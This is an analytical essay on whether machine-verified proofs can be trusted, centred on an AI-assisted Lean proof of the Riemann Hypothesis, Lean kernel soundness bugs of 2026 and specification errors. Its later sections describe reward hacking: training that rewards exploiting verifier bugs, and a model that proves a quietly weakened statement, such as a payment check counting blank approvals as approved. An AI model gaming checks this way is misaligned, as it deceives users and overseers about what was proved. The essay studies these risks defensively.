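Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through them for Alpöge's proof:

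1. Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used the one-line definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement? Comparator, a tool made for this purpose, confirmed that it does.
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? Every kernel that people tried accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

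On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length. The communities ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They used an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with the checks.

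Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. ENTER.CO and HeadTopics describe where they stood on 22 November:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Rebuild the proof on an isolated machine | Identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes |
| nanoda, an independent checker | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, another independent checker | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
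| lean4lean, a third checker | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| Lean's official kernel on the complete export | Still running, though it had accepted each file separately |

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also compiled the files and examined the axioms, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. A sceptic doesn't have to trust any of these people. For example, Lean FRO's website lists a donation from Harmonic, an AI company, but anyone worried by this could download Alpöge's files and run a checker that Lean FRO didn't write.

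The checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the checks don't extend to broader classes of functions.

Before formal checking became practical, checking a proof could take years and still leave more doubt than a formal check would. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was right. James Maynard of Oxford was about as sure of Alpöge's proof almost at once, and Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* quotes him as "98 or 99 percent certain". After his own checks, Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

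Within hours of Alpöge's proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who says he worked on it for twelve years without AI. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Masullo's proof has no Lean version. Mathematicians were still working through it after Lean FRO had endorsed Alpöge's. A sceptic therefore had better grounds for believing Alpöge's proof, which a machine had checked but nobody understood, than Masullo's, even though Masullo had written his for people to read.

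The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. By early December it had moved the problem from "unsolved" to "active", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The institute's rules normally require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

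The Lean files don't show how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof. By his account, he started work in earnest on 6 October, made the breakthrough on 15 November and had the generalised version a day later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says he replaced the technique with a series of mathematical transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

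International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the note doesn't identify the version of Claude. According to Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*, the published documents also give no procedure that the public could follow to repeat the work. A prospective customer can therefore be sure that the theorem is true without knowing how much of the proof she could have got from Claude herself.

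Alpöge published the proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be wrong. The timing is a reason to want independent evidence of how much Claude contributed, though it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

Researchers can disclose more than this. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt that labels every paragraph as human- or AI-written and links to the prompts and transcripts. In an account of an earlier result on the zeta function, Anthropic named the two employees who examined Claude's work and the one who helped it produce a Lean version. Transcripts let outsiders judge how much help a model had, though an author can leave out unsuccessful conversations.

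### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called Alpöge's formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. That includes Alpöge, who admits in a footnote that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them relies on a machine-written summary, and he warns that it "might make zero sense". He refers anyone in doubt to the Lean code.

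For some purposes it is enough to know that the theorem is true. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds, then ...". Where such a result needs only the version Alpöge proved, they can now drop the "if" without having to understand his proof.

But mathematicians mostly wanted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for the ideas it would contain. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the remark and predicts that mathematicians will spend months looking for such insights in the proof. Maynard says somebody now has to pick out the essential ideas from the huge formalisation.

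That may be harder than it was for OpenAI's weaker result. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with", whereas Alpöge's looked completely different at first glance.

Mathematicians were complaining about secrecy and unreadable proofs before Alpöge's announcement. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many criticised the AI companies for flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers while keeping details of other results secret. They said secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress. They also said the companies were not keeping their promises to be more open. Buzzard told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job. The Association for Human Mathematics has since objected to presenting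 work of this kind as an advance for mathematics. Other researchers dismissed that objection as defending a guild.

OpenAI could answer the complaint about secrecy by releasing the Yang–Mills proof. Alpöge has already released everything a checker needs, but his proof is still unreadable. He says the written version is a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages and that it would have been wrong to publish it in that state. He also says he feels guilty about giving people the result without an explanation, and he intends to understand the argument and then "to write it properly".

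## Whether the verifier is sound

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof, so belief in it rests on the programs that checked it. The first premise of the argument for acting on accepted answers is that such a program, V, is sound. This premise can fail in three ways. The theory, meaning the axioms and rules of inference that V applies, may allow proofs of false statements. V's design, meaning the procedure its code is supposed to follow, may accept false claims even if the theory is fine. Or the code may not follow the design, even if the design is correct.

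None of this is a serious worry for greatest common divisors, because the theory is school arithmetic, the design is two checks with a short proof, and the code is a few lines long. Proof assistants and long interactive proofs are much more complicated.

### The consistency of the theory

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that implemented an inconsistent theory perfectly would accept a proof that 0 = 1. Kang and Kim distinguish the soundness of a verifier from the soundness of its theory because neither implies the other.

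For many claims, the user only needs the theory used in the proof to be consistent. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a theory T proves it, but some even number n is a counterexample. A finite calculation that tries every pair of primes below n would confirm the counterexample. T contains arithmetic and can reproduce that calculation, so T also proves that n is not the sum of two primes, which makes T inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, the conjecture is true. Kang and Kim give this argument for every claim that all numbers satisfy some condition that a finite calculation can test. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of this kind.

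But T cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, including Lean's. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. His first theorem shows that if T is consistent, it does not prove G. The reasoning behind this is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T proves

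Con(T) → G,

where Con(T) is the formal statement that T is consistent. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do. A proof of Con(T) within T would be worthless in any case, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

A stronger theory can prove Con(T), but then the user has to trust the stronger theory. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved the consistency of an earlier version of Lean's theory from standard set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. The remaining evidence is that mathematicians have worked with closely related theories for decades without finding a contradiction. No proof can completely remove the need for trust, but an inconsistent theory is probably the user's smallest risk. The faults people found in Lean in 2026 were all in its software.

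### Mistakes in the design

An interactive proof depends on a theorem that limits its soundness error, and that theorem can be wrong. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) lists such errors in published systems. One paper understated the probability of successful cheating. Another system was insecure because its public setup data contained extra information, a flaw that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

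To rule out such errors for the sum-check protocol, researchers proved its soundness in the proof assistant Isabelle. For a polynomial in m variables of degree d, with arithmetic modulo p, the soundness error (the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim) is at most md/p. The theorem covers the protocol, but a program that implements it may still contain bugs.

Developers often want to avoid the exchange of messages between prover and verifier. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes the verifier's random challenges itself, from a hash of the messages so far, and sends everything at once. If the designers leave a value out of the hash, a cheating prover can choose that value after it knows the challenge. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues report that one published description had this kind of fault, which affected several implementations. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and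 Soukhanov found that an interactive proof can lose its soundness when it is made non-interactive in this way.

### What a small kernel is for

Proof assistants are large programs, and nearly all of them have had bugs that let users prove false statements. Since the 1970s, designers have tried to limit this risk to a small kernel. In Isabelle, for example, the programming language allows only the kernel to create theorems, so every search tool has to go through the kernel. In Lean, the search tools write out a complete proof for the kernel to check. Anyone auditing the logic can therefore concentrate on the kernel.

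This makes faults rarer and easier to find but does not rule them out. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Lean's kernel also does more than apply a few simple rules. When a user defines a new type of object, such as a list or a tree, the kernel generates a rule for proofs by induction about those objects. If the kernel accepts a flawed definition, the rule may be flawed too, and one flawed rule can be enough to prove anything. To save time, the kernel also stores the results of earlier comparisons and uses an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers. In 2026, faults were found in all three of these functions.

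### The Lean bugs of 2026

In December 2025, Jason Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's chat that AI models had rarely exploited Lean's quirks, but that this could become more common. The following summer, people using AI models found a series of kernel bugs.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one kind of declaration, the kernel failed to reject variables that nothing had introduced. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. But the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible.

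On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to the forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used the bug behind the disproof as part of the launch of his company, which relies on a formally verified checker called Candle.

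On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel translates some complicated type definitions into simpler ones before checking them. The translation dropped certain parts, so the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but the older version had an unrelated fault and failed to verify a name they contained. The Lean team wrote a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day. Nanoda's fault had been public for about a week, and a fix was already available.

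Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug. De Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

It did. The release of 10 August included fixes for three more soundness bugs, according to Lean's notes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which he had found using the company's internal models. Lean released fixes for them on 21 August:

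- The kernel stored earlier comparisons in a way that could change its answer to a later one. It now stores each pair separately.
- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it sometimes treated the answer as "no". It now rejects the expression.
- A counter in the runtime, the software that manages Lean's memory, could overflow and corrupt the memory. The counter now stops at its limit.

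The same release required a newer version of the arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce wrong results. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe further defensive checks. According to the notes, Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources rather than for people who check only their own work.

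Another fault lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that the security company wrote after using GPT-5.6 to find a bug in Lean. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a text-handling function returned a different result from its logical definition. To exploit the difference, the proof had to trust Lean's compiler. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, so a user who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it.

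### Which checks stopped the false proofs

Lean's documentation distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from authors who may be trying to mislead. For proofs of the second kind, it recommends a tool called Comparator together with external checkers, a combination that Lean's developers call the "Gold Standard". The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem without a proof, and lists the axioms she will allow. Comparator then takes four steps:

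1. It compiles the submitted solution in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the proof to a file that contains no runnable code.
3. It compares the exported theorem with the one in the challenge file and checks which axioms the proof uses.
4. It gives the exported proof to the official kernel and, if the user has chosen this option, to nanoda.

A malicious metaprogram can run only in the sandbox, so it can't interfere with the kernel in step 4. But an exported proof can exploit a fault in the kernel's logic, as the Collatz disproof did. The sample configuration in Lean's guide to Comparator leaves nanoda off, so a user who copied it would have relied on the official kernel alone.

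| Fault | Fix released | What stops a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that nothing introduced | 22 July | Comparator |
| Unchecked parts of type definitions (Collatz) | 28 July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Stored comparisons | 21 August | Nanoda |
| Expressions wrongly treated as non-propositions | 21 August | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Overflowing counter | 21 August | Nanoda and other kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
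| Text function (Fermat) | 14 September | A check of the axioms |

Nanoda would have rejected several of these false proofs, but it accepted the one in the fourth row. A user who ran Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda would have accepted that proof until the August fix.

### Why two checkers may fail together

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated. If the flawed proofs result from honest mistakes, about one in a million will get past both kernels. A third such kernel would reduce that to one in a billion.

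An adversary, however, searches for a flawed proof that passes both kernels instead of picking one at random. In the Collatz disproof, the official kernel's fault made the old nanoda's easier to exploit. The official kernel ignored part of the proof, so that part could contain whatever the old nanoda got wrong. If faults always combined so easily, each additional kernel would only force the adversary to find one more fault. The adversary's work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of kernels, while the chance of an accidental failure would shrink exponentially. In practice, one kernel may reject the input that exploits another, so extra kernels can add more work than that.

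Different kernels can also share a fault. The Collatz bug affected lean4lean, another checker, because its developers had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on a site that tests Lean checkers, warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean's acceptance of the Riemann proof therefore adds less evidence than nanoda's. Even nanoda, which Bailey wrote separately, shared the official kernel's fault listed in the fourth row of the table. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* objects that Lean's theory is defined only by what the kernel accepts. If so, people who write new kernels may have to consult the official one on difficult cases and could copy its mistakes.

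### Training against a verifier

A rare bug may do little harm if nobody looks for it, but training a model against V amounts to a search for bugs. In RLVF, the trainer reinforces every attempt V accepts. Suppose that in a million attempts at a theorem, a model finds 99 valid proofs and one exploit. Then 1% of the reinforced attempts are exploits. If the theorem is false, or too hard for the model to prove, there are no valid proofs and all the reinforcement goes to exploits. An exploit that proves a contradiction also works for every other theorem, so a model that has learned it will be rewarded for it throughout training. Repeated attempts at an open problem also select for exploits, even without training, because the software stops at the first proof V accepts.

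This objection concerns the definition of soundness, which covers every possible prover. If the verifier has a fault that reliably makes it accept a false claim, its soundness error s is 1, however unlikely an honest user is to trigger the fault.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, such a proof of a significant result passes Comparator and experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. A proof of a wrongly stated theorem would also count. Max argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on Lean and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company was looking for the Lean bugs it found or whether its models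 found some of them while trying to earn rewards. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will find the flaw within 48 hours.

The 2026 bugs show that models can help people find faults in kernels. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training will teach models to exploit such faults unprompted, because most known cases come from people who were looking for bugs or demonstrating them.

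### Fixing bugs and rechecking proofs

One reply to the objection is that bugs in V are easier to repair than a model's tendency to make mistakes. A single fix protects everyone who installs it, and users can recheck their old proofs with the repaired kernel, as Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to do. Rechecking is often quick; nanoda needed less than half an hour for the whole Riemann proof. The bug also becomes a test for other kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* applies a test, based on one of the bugs OpenAI reported, to at least a dozen checkers.

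This works well for mathematicians, who can withdraw a theorem if its proof fails the new check, but it helps less when someone has already acted on the proof. If a company installed a supposedly safe program on 26 July and attackers broke in on 27 July, a better kernel on 28 July came too late to prevent the break-in.

Interactive proofs are harder to recheck than written ones. If the fault was in how V made its final decision, a corrected V can recheck a saved record of the exchange. But if V's challenges were predictable, the record is worthless, because the prover could have prepared its replies. The user would then have to repeat the exchange, which requires the developer's model again.

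Fixing known bugs doesn't show that none remain. Kang and Kim point out that a kernel's soundness is a claim about every possible input, which no finite list of tests can establish. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that an experimental version of nanoda passed all 49 soundness tests, but an attacker would look for a fault that none of those tests covers.

### More kernels and verified kernels

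Lean's developers encourage people to write more kernels. According to slides by Lean (2026), anyone can submit one to the arena, where disagreements between kernels expose bugs that running either kernel alone would not reveal. A user can likewise check her own proof with several separately written kernels and act on it only if all of them accept it.

A mathematical proof that the kernel is correct would go further, because it would cover every input. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a partial proof for a Lean kernel written in Lean, and reports finding a soundness bug in the process. But according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the formal treatment does not yet cover nested type definitions, the kind involved in the Collatz bug. This gap left Lean4Lean exposed to a fault in a part that nobody had verified.

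Circularity is also a problem if a proof about a kernel relies on the same kernel. *A self-verifying theorem prover* addresses this by starting with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to audit, then building up to an eleventh checker that accepts much shorter proofs. Each new checker must be proved sound, so people don't have to audit the most complicated one by hand.

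A proof within T can establish that a kernel accepts only valid proofs in T, but Gödel's theorem prevents it from establishing that T is consistent. The same limit applies to the correctness proofs of the two formally verified checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, unless those correctness proofs assume a stronger theory.

A verified kernel also depends on the software around it. The overflowing counter, the faulty arithmetic library and the mismatch in the text function were all outside the kernel's logic. A careful user has reason to want both a verified kernel and kernels that use other languages and libraries. The other kernels can catch some of these faults, and verification can catch logical mistakes that several kernels share.

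Thomas relies mainly on inspection. Comparator's exported file contains no code that can interfere with an investigation, so experts can examine it with any number of tools. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error when written as ordinary Lean source, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks what the kernel missed. Thomas suggests automating this test for every definition in a suspicious proof.

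But people will only find a false proof if someone is suspicious enough to look. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts at once, and reviewers soon found the trick, but a false proof that one customer's program is secure may never get a second look. The customer can run Comparator and several current kernels, which protects her much better than the developer's word does. She still can't calculate a soundness error for them, because she doesn't know whether they still contain a fault or whether the model that wrote the proof has found it.

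## Whether the verified statement is the one the user meant

Even a faultless kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. If that statement differs from what the user wanted to know, V can correctly accept the proof and she can still act on a wrong answer. Let q be the probability that the specification is wrong for her question, and let s be V's soundness error. The probability that she acts on a given wrong answer is then at most q + s. If one specification in twenty is wrong, this bound is about 5% whether s is one in a million or zero. The second premise, that the specification matches her question, is the assumption that q is zero.

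### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that it works. Her specification says that the output list is in order. If the output has m items, this means

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every i from 1 to m − 1.

The model sends a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring items that could be in the wrong order, so the condition holds. The proof is trivial, and V correctly accepts it. A program that always returns a list containing only the number 7 would pass for the same reason.

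The programmer forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every number occurs equally often in both lists. With this condition added, the empty list fails for the input 3, 1, 3 because it doesn't contain two 3s. If she required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, the output 1, 3 would pass even though it is missing a 3. Only one list is both in order and a rearrangement of a given input, so the two conditions together determine what the program returns.

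The two conditions don't restrict how the program produces its output. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds one that is ascending meets both. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 77 years to try them all. To exclude such a program, the specification has to limit the number of steps. It also has to limit memory, or the program could write out all the orderings before checking any.

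The two conditions leave more gaps when the items are not plain numbers. If the programmer sorts customer records by surname, the program may put two customers called Smith in either order, which could undo any earlier sort by first name. The conditions also do not forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to somebody else.

Contradictory assumptions can also leave a specification that rules out no programs. Suppose it covers only lists that meet certain requirements, and no list can meet them all. Every program then satisfies it, including one that does nothing. If there are thirty requirements, the contradiction might be hard to spot.

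### Bugs in verified software

Specialists make similar mistakes in much larger programs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that run on several computers at once and came with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

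None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply. But a proof about a distributed system has to make assumptions about how files and messages behave, and a user who read only the theorem would not have known that much of the connecting code did not satisfy them.

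In Philipp's AI-written system, the same kind of gap let an altered checker pass formal verification even though it printed "verified" for rejected proofs.

Several companies now want to verify ordinary software with AI. Cade Metz of The New York Times describes the start-up &Truth, which hopes to finish in hours or days verification work that takes experts years by hand. He reports that training AI for this work is much harder than training it for mathematics, where the rules have been settled for centuries. Somebody first has to write down how an application should behave, and its designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

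In security, Kang and Kim treat a program as safe if no input leads to a violation, however many steps the program runs. Someone has to define a violation before proving this. If the definition includes writing outside the program's own memory but not revealing a password, a program that shows the password to anyone who asks can be provably safe. Kang and Kim therefore say that a proof of safety moves the risk elsewhere and does not remove it completely.

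### Theorems that prove less than people think

In mathematics the specification is the statement of the theorem, and a correct statement may be narrower than readers assume. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is an example. The Next Web quotes the company as saying that it resolved the problem by establishing statement "C", and also "D", of the official formulation. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which relays reporting by Scientific American, notes that the official wording allows the outside force on which the result relies. But mathematicians care more about the case without an outside force, which is still open. Someone who had heard only that a machine had verified "the Navier–Stokes solution" could easily think that case was settled.

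The dispute over Yang–Mills theory is sharper. The committee of physicists that was holding OpenAI's proof has since released the proof's Lean code, but not the written explanation. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the code proves only "weak existence". Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties a physical theory needs. The official description of the prize problem states that weak existence does not count as a solution to the existence part unless further properties, such as the mass gap, are proved.

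If the post is right, OpenAI's announcement is misleading in calling the result part of the prize problem, even if the code is free of errors. Someone who knows the field has to compare the formal statement with the official one, because running Lean again won't settle the matter.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both as a 166-page paper and as a Lean proof, which GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they contain different arguments, so verifying the Lean proof does not confirm the paper's argument.

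One difference is in a step where the paper solves an auxiliary equation with input F and solution φ. The paper needs to show that φ cannot vary too wildly if F is well behaved. According to the paper, controlling the first m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to control the first m derivatives of φ. The Lean version requires controlling the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how each version adds up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k, and solve the equation for each wave separately. This involves dividing by a number that can be about as small as 1/(1 + |k|), which uses up one derivative's worth of control. With four extra derivatives, three are left over, and the terms of the series shrink like

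1/(1 + |k|)³.

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so such a series has a finite sum whenever its exponent is above 2, and an exponent of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4 and therefore needs a fifth derivative. Its result is weaker because it assumes more about F, so it neither confirms nor refutes the paper's estimate.

In the second example, the Lean proof departs further from the paper. To show that two solutions of the equations must be identical, the paper bounds the effect of their difference in pressure near the edge of a large ball. This bound depends on a single measure of how much the two velocities differ. The bound in Lean also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare, and that the paper's bound does not follow from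 the one in Lean.

According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. In the study, GPT-6 Astra described each of the two examples after about three minutes, but the researchers had told it which estimate to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation.

The finding does not cast doubt on the theorem. Lean accepted a proof of the final statement, and a proof can be valid without following the paper. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but make no claim about whether the paper's argument is right. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen himself thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy and says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

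That reply is plausible, and it is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But it is also an admission that the paper has no machine-checked proof. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives in her own work can't cite Lean. She has to check the argument herself or wait for others to do so. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think any human had completely verified the proof.

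### Why a translation can drift

Bastounis and colleagues explain how such a mismatch can arise. The model starts with a formal theorem and a written proof, drafts a Lean version of the proof, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the draft with the written proof. If a written step is wrong, or merely awkward to formalise, replacing it may be the quickest way to finish.

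A small example makes this visible. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof. The false proof factorised the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)².

The factorisation in the written proof is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the Lean version might conclude that the written proof was right. In a tutoring program, a student could get full marks for a proof containing a basic mistake.

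In this example only the proof changed, not the theorem. The user faces a greater danger if the statement changes too. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a model asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" could mistakenly write "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would also accept a proof of that statement, since both are true.

A mistranslation can also hide in a definition that looks right. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

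x₁ + x₂ − n = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation, so r has no meaning. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore quietly takes n = 0 and r = 1, and accepts the remark as a theorem about a number that the textbook never defined.

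The mistake is easy to spot here, but Bastounis and colleagues show that for more complicated equations of the same kind, no algorithm can always tell whether n exists, even if it could solve the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop). They conclude that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully and also recognise every text it ought to refuse. This worst-case limit comes from equations built to be difficult, so it is little guide to how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary question, such as a student's algebra problem. Measured error rates are more informative for ordinary questions, and a cautious translator could refuse whenever it is unsure.

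### How well models write specifications

Such error rates are hard to measure, because a specification can be valid Lean and still describe the wrong behaviour. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives models 189 programming tasks in Lean. Each task has a reference specification and examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, so a model's specification can fail by allowing a wrong output or excluding a right one. The best model wrote specifications that avoided both faults for only about half of the tasks.

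*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. For each of 161 problems, the model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to one the researchers kept hidden while the model wrote its own. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. The best systems completed both tasks for one problem. Some of the other 160 specifications may have been correct, because a model can write a good specification and fail to prove the equivalence.

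Models do far better when someone else supplies the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collects more than 12,000 formal specifications, models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean. The tasks differ from those in the other two benchmarks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

All three studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But training gives models a clear signal when a proof fails and usually none when a specification is subtly wrong. If proofs become reliable faster than specifications, specification errors will cause a growing share of the wrong answers that are accepted.

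A much larger attempt at translation went badly in 2026. In the spring, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote reactions from the Lean community. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent said that in the algebraic geometry folder, the roughly 60% the AI had proved was already in Lean's library, and that it had failed on everything else.

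These comments cover only part of the collection and aren't a systematic audit, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. But they do show that Lean's acceptance of 45,000 declarations was weak evidence that the declarations matched the books. Meta's project also had the translations checked for faithfulness, mostly by other AI models.

### A model that writes both the statement and the proof

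The student from the first example doesn't write Lean. If she asks a model to translate her question, answer it and prove the answer, she gets a formal statement, a proof and V's result. V checks the proof of that statement, but not whether the statement matches her question. She still has to trust the model for that, which she had hoped to avoid.

A dishonest model can mislead a user by proving a true statement that differs from the one the user meant. This can be trivial, whereas proving a false statement to a sound verifier is practically impossible. Suppose a company asks for a payment program and a proof that it never sends money without approval. The model writes a definition of "approved" that includes payments whose approval field is blank. The theorem has the right name and reads correctly, and its proof is valid, but the program sends money that nobody has approved.

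An honest model can learn to make the same mistakes that a dishonest model would make on purpose. If training rewards it whenever V accepts, a statement that is slightly too weak earns the reward with less work than the right one.

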